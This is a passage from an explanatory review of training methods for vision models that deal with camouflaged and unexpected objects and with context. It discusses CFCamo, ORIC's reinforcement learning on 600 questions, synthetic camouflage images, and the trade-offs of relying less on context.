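When trained without the emptied copies, the model drew a box on at least 99.6% of the originals and on nearly all the copies. This shows that training only on images with a target can ruin a model's ability to report an empty scene. Li and colleagues describe the change as removing the "coupling" between the two images, but it removed the emptied images as well as the reward that linked them to the originals, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pairing itself contributes.

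Another experiment suggests that adding empty scenes is not enough. Li and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 separate examples by ordinary supervised learning, in which it copies correct answers, and varied the ratio of animal photographs to empty scenes. With three animal photographs for every empty scene, the model drew a box on 90.4% of CAMO's originals but recognised only 49.2% of the emptied copies as empty. With the ratio reversed, it recognised every emptied copy but drew a box on just 16.4% of the originals. Pair accuracy peaked at 59.2% with an equal mix, slightly below the original model's 60.8%.

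The training objective therefore seems to matter as well as the data. The comparison is not exact, though, because reinforcement learning used about 2,020 pairs and supervised learning only 1,000 single images. CFCamo may also have learned to recognise traces of the inpainting. That objection doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' result, because they retrained RUN with ordinary photographs of empty scenes and also greatly reduced false detections.

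### Six hundred questions about unexpected objects

ORIC (Li et al.) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning to improve its answers about unexpected objects. The 600 training questions were of the same two kinds as those in ORIC-Bench, but were about COCO training photographs.

For each question, the model produced eight answers. An answer earned one point for being correct and one for following the required format. Training then compared each answer with the others:

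relative reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all eight answers follow the format but only two are correct. The correct answers score 2 and the others 1, so the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The relative rewards are about +1.7 for the correct answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all eight are correct, every relative reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Questions the model sometimes gets wrong are therefore much more useful than easy ones, which may help explain how as few as 600 questions had an effect.

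| Result on ORIC-Bench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 79.55 | 82.79 |
| Present objects found | 74.6% | 75.9% |
| Absent objects correctly rejected | 84.7% | 89.8% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false detections. Out of 1,000 questions of each kind, the model correctly rejected about 51 more absent objects but found only about 14 more that were present. Training did little to reduce errors like the missed train in the office.

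A model could also get every question right with a shortcut, saying that unexpected objects are present and expected ones are absent, because this is true of every object in the questions. The small gain on present objects suggests that the model did not learn this shortcut to any great extent. Its score on AMBER, a separate test that also covers objects' attributes and relations, rose from 87.5 to 90.5, which is further evidence against the shortcut. On HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, its score barely changed (69.4 to 69.8).

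Prompting the original model to reason step by step lowered its F1 to 78.5, so such reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. But comparing the trained model with the original can't show how much of the gain came from the unusual questions and how much from extra practice with yes-or-no questions. A comparison with a control model trained the same way on 600 ordinary questions would show this.

### Training on synthetic camouflage

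Generated images can also provide more examples of camouflage. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Camouflaged Image Synthesis Is All You Need to Boost Camouflaged Detection*, kept hidden animals from real photographs and generated new surroundings for them. They first replaced everything outside the animal with random noise:

input = photograph × mask + noise × (1 − mask)

The mask was 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere, so the animal's pixels stayed the same. A generator then replaced the noise with a background. A classifier trained to distinguish camouflage photographs from ordinary ones guided the generator towards backgrounds that hid the animal. The original mask served as the label for each new image.

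Zhang and colleagues added these images to the training data of SINet-V2, a camouflage model, and reported better results than earlier methods on COD10K, CAMO and CHAMELEON. However, they describe training the generator on all three collections, and CHAMELEON has only 76 images and no separate training set, so some test photographs may have influenced the generated images. They also monitored the detector on CAMO's test photographs during training, which could inflate the CAMO result if it influenced their choice of model.

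This method varies the background but adds no new animals or poses. Every generated image contains a hidden animal, so generating more would not teach a model to recognise an empty scene.

### The cost of ignoring context

Training a model to rely less on context can make it worse at recognising small or blurred objects. If the pixels of a blurred shape favour "car" by 2 to 1 and a street setting favours a car by 10 to 1, a model that uses both gets odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. A model that ignores the street gets 2 to 1, or 67%. The loss would be negligible with a sharp image, which is why CRTNet relies less on context when the object is clear.

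The typicality gap can narrow even when a detector gets worse on both typical and atypical photographs. Mosaic, which combines four training images into one, reduced Co-DINO's gap on real photographs from 9.2 to 6.4 points, but it also lowered AP by 7.1 points on typical photographs and 4.3 points on atypical ones.

The version of DINOv3 with a frozen network shows a more genuine trade-off. With X-Paste and AAS, its score on atypical COCO photographs rose by 1.0 point, while its score on typical ones fell by 1.7. If x is the share of atypical photographs, the gain and loss balance when:

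1.0 × x = 1.7 × (1 − x), so x = 1.7 / 2.7 = 63%

By this rough estimate, the change lowers the average score unless almost two-thirds of the photographs are atypical. It could still be worthwhile if missing an unexpected object is much more dangerous than missing an expected one. But the trade-off is not inevitable, because DINOv3 improved on both kinds of photograph when Gairola and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network.

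Removing context from the training images worked less well than varying it. Gairola and colleagues took the 35,858 COCO training photographs that contained exactly two classes and erased one class from each by inpainting. The edited photographs showed the model more objects alone but did not pair them with new ones. After DINOv3 trained on both the edited and unchanged photographs, its gap on generated scenes narrowed only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, while its gap on real photographs widened from 4.8 to 5.2. Its overall score on COCO also fell, from 80.9 to 80.1.

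Overall scores don't show whether the losses fall mainly on small or blurred objects. Measuring that would require testing the same model before and after the change on such objects in their usual settings, where context helps most.
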